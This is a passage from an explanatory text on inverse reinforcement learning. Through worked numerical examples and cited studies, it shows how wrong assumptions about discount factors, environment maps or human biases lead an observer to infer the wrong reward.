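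The damage depends on how the assistant plans and what else the observer assumes. If the assistant also plans with 0.5, it goes to C, because the two errors cancel as long as the environment stays the same. If the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state, it infers (0, 0.36, 1.8), and the assistant again goes to C. Skalse and Abate warn that their negative results may not hold when the observer restricts the possible rewards in this way.

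A state-only reward doesn't always help, though, especially when some rewards take longer to reach than others. In the environment where the agent can reach B only from A, an optimal demonstrator that stays in C showed that B's reward was at most 1.11. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.5, this limit rises to 2, because the detour to B seems less worthwhile. The observer could then infer a reward of 1.5 for B, and an assistant that uses this reward but plans with a discount factor of 0.9 would leave C for B. If B's true reward is 0.2, leaving C loses 7.38.

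Small errors should usually do less harm. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give similar policies, but leave the analysis to later work. If the observer in the example assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the bonus for arriving in A is only 0.01 × v(A). A then looks better than C only if v(A) exceeds 90, which requires rewards almost that large. A modest limit on the size of rewards rules out this case, although the exact guarantee still fails.

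If the observer has the wrong map of the environment, the inferred reward can be the reverse of the true one. Suppose the observer thinks that button C leads to A and button A leads to C. A state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour is then (1, 0.2, 0), and an assistant that maximises this reward using the correct map goes to A. The same error occurs if the observer's map is correct but the demonstrator confused the two buttons.

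Travel data contain many errors of this kind. A driver may never have heard of a shortcut, or a road may have been closed on the day of the trip. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of route and activity choice, that a flexible reward can absorb unavailable alternatives, congestion and errors in the recorded trips. The fitted reward is then low for a closed road, as if drivers disliked it, and it predicts their routes correctly only until the road reopens.

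### When a known mistake helps

Irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the observer knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person who can go for either of two rewards near a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

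Suppose falling into the hole is worth −10 and happens half the time, and the larger reward is worth 4. Trying for that reward is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average, so a rational person stays away. An optimist who thinks the chance of falling is only 10% expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 and goes. An observer who knows about the optimism learns which reward is larger, but one who assumes the person is rational concludes that the reward must be worth at least 10. An assistant that acts on this conclusion walks towards the hole.

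The benefit therefore comes from knowing the bias. Skalse and Abate report in their longer paper that Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

Field experiments can test a model on real people without knowing their rewards. Researchers fit the model to a control group, use it to predict how people will respond to a change, and compare the prediction with the behaviour of a group that experienced the change. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues' study of serial fiction as successes. Such tests are still rare in some fields. Tran and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well models of travel behaviour predict the effects of actual interventions.

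A correct prediction supports one model over another only if the two predicted different things. In the three-state example, closing the way to C would not distinguish the true reward from the short-sighted one, but swapping two buttons would, if the demonstrator knows about the swap.
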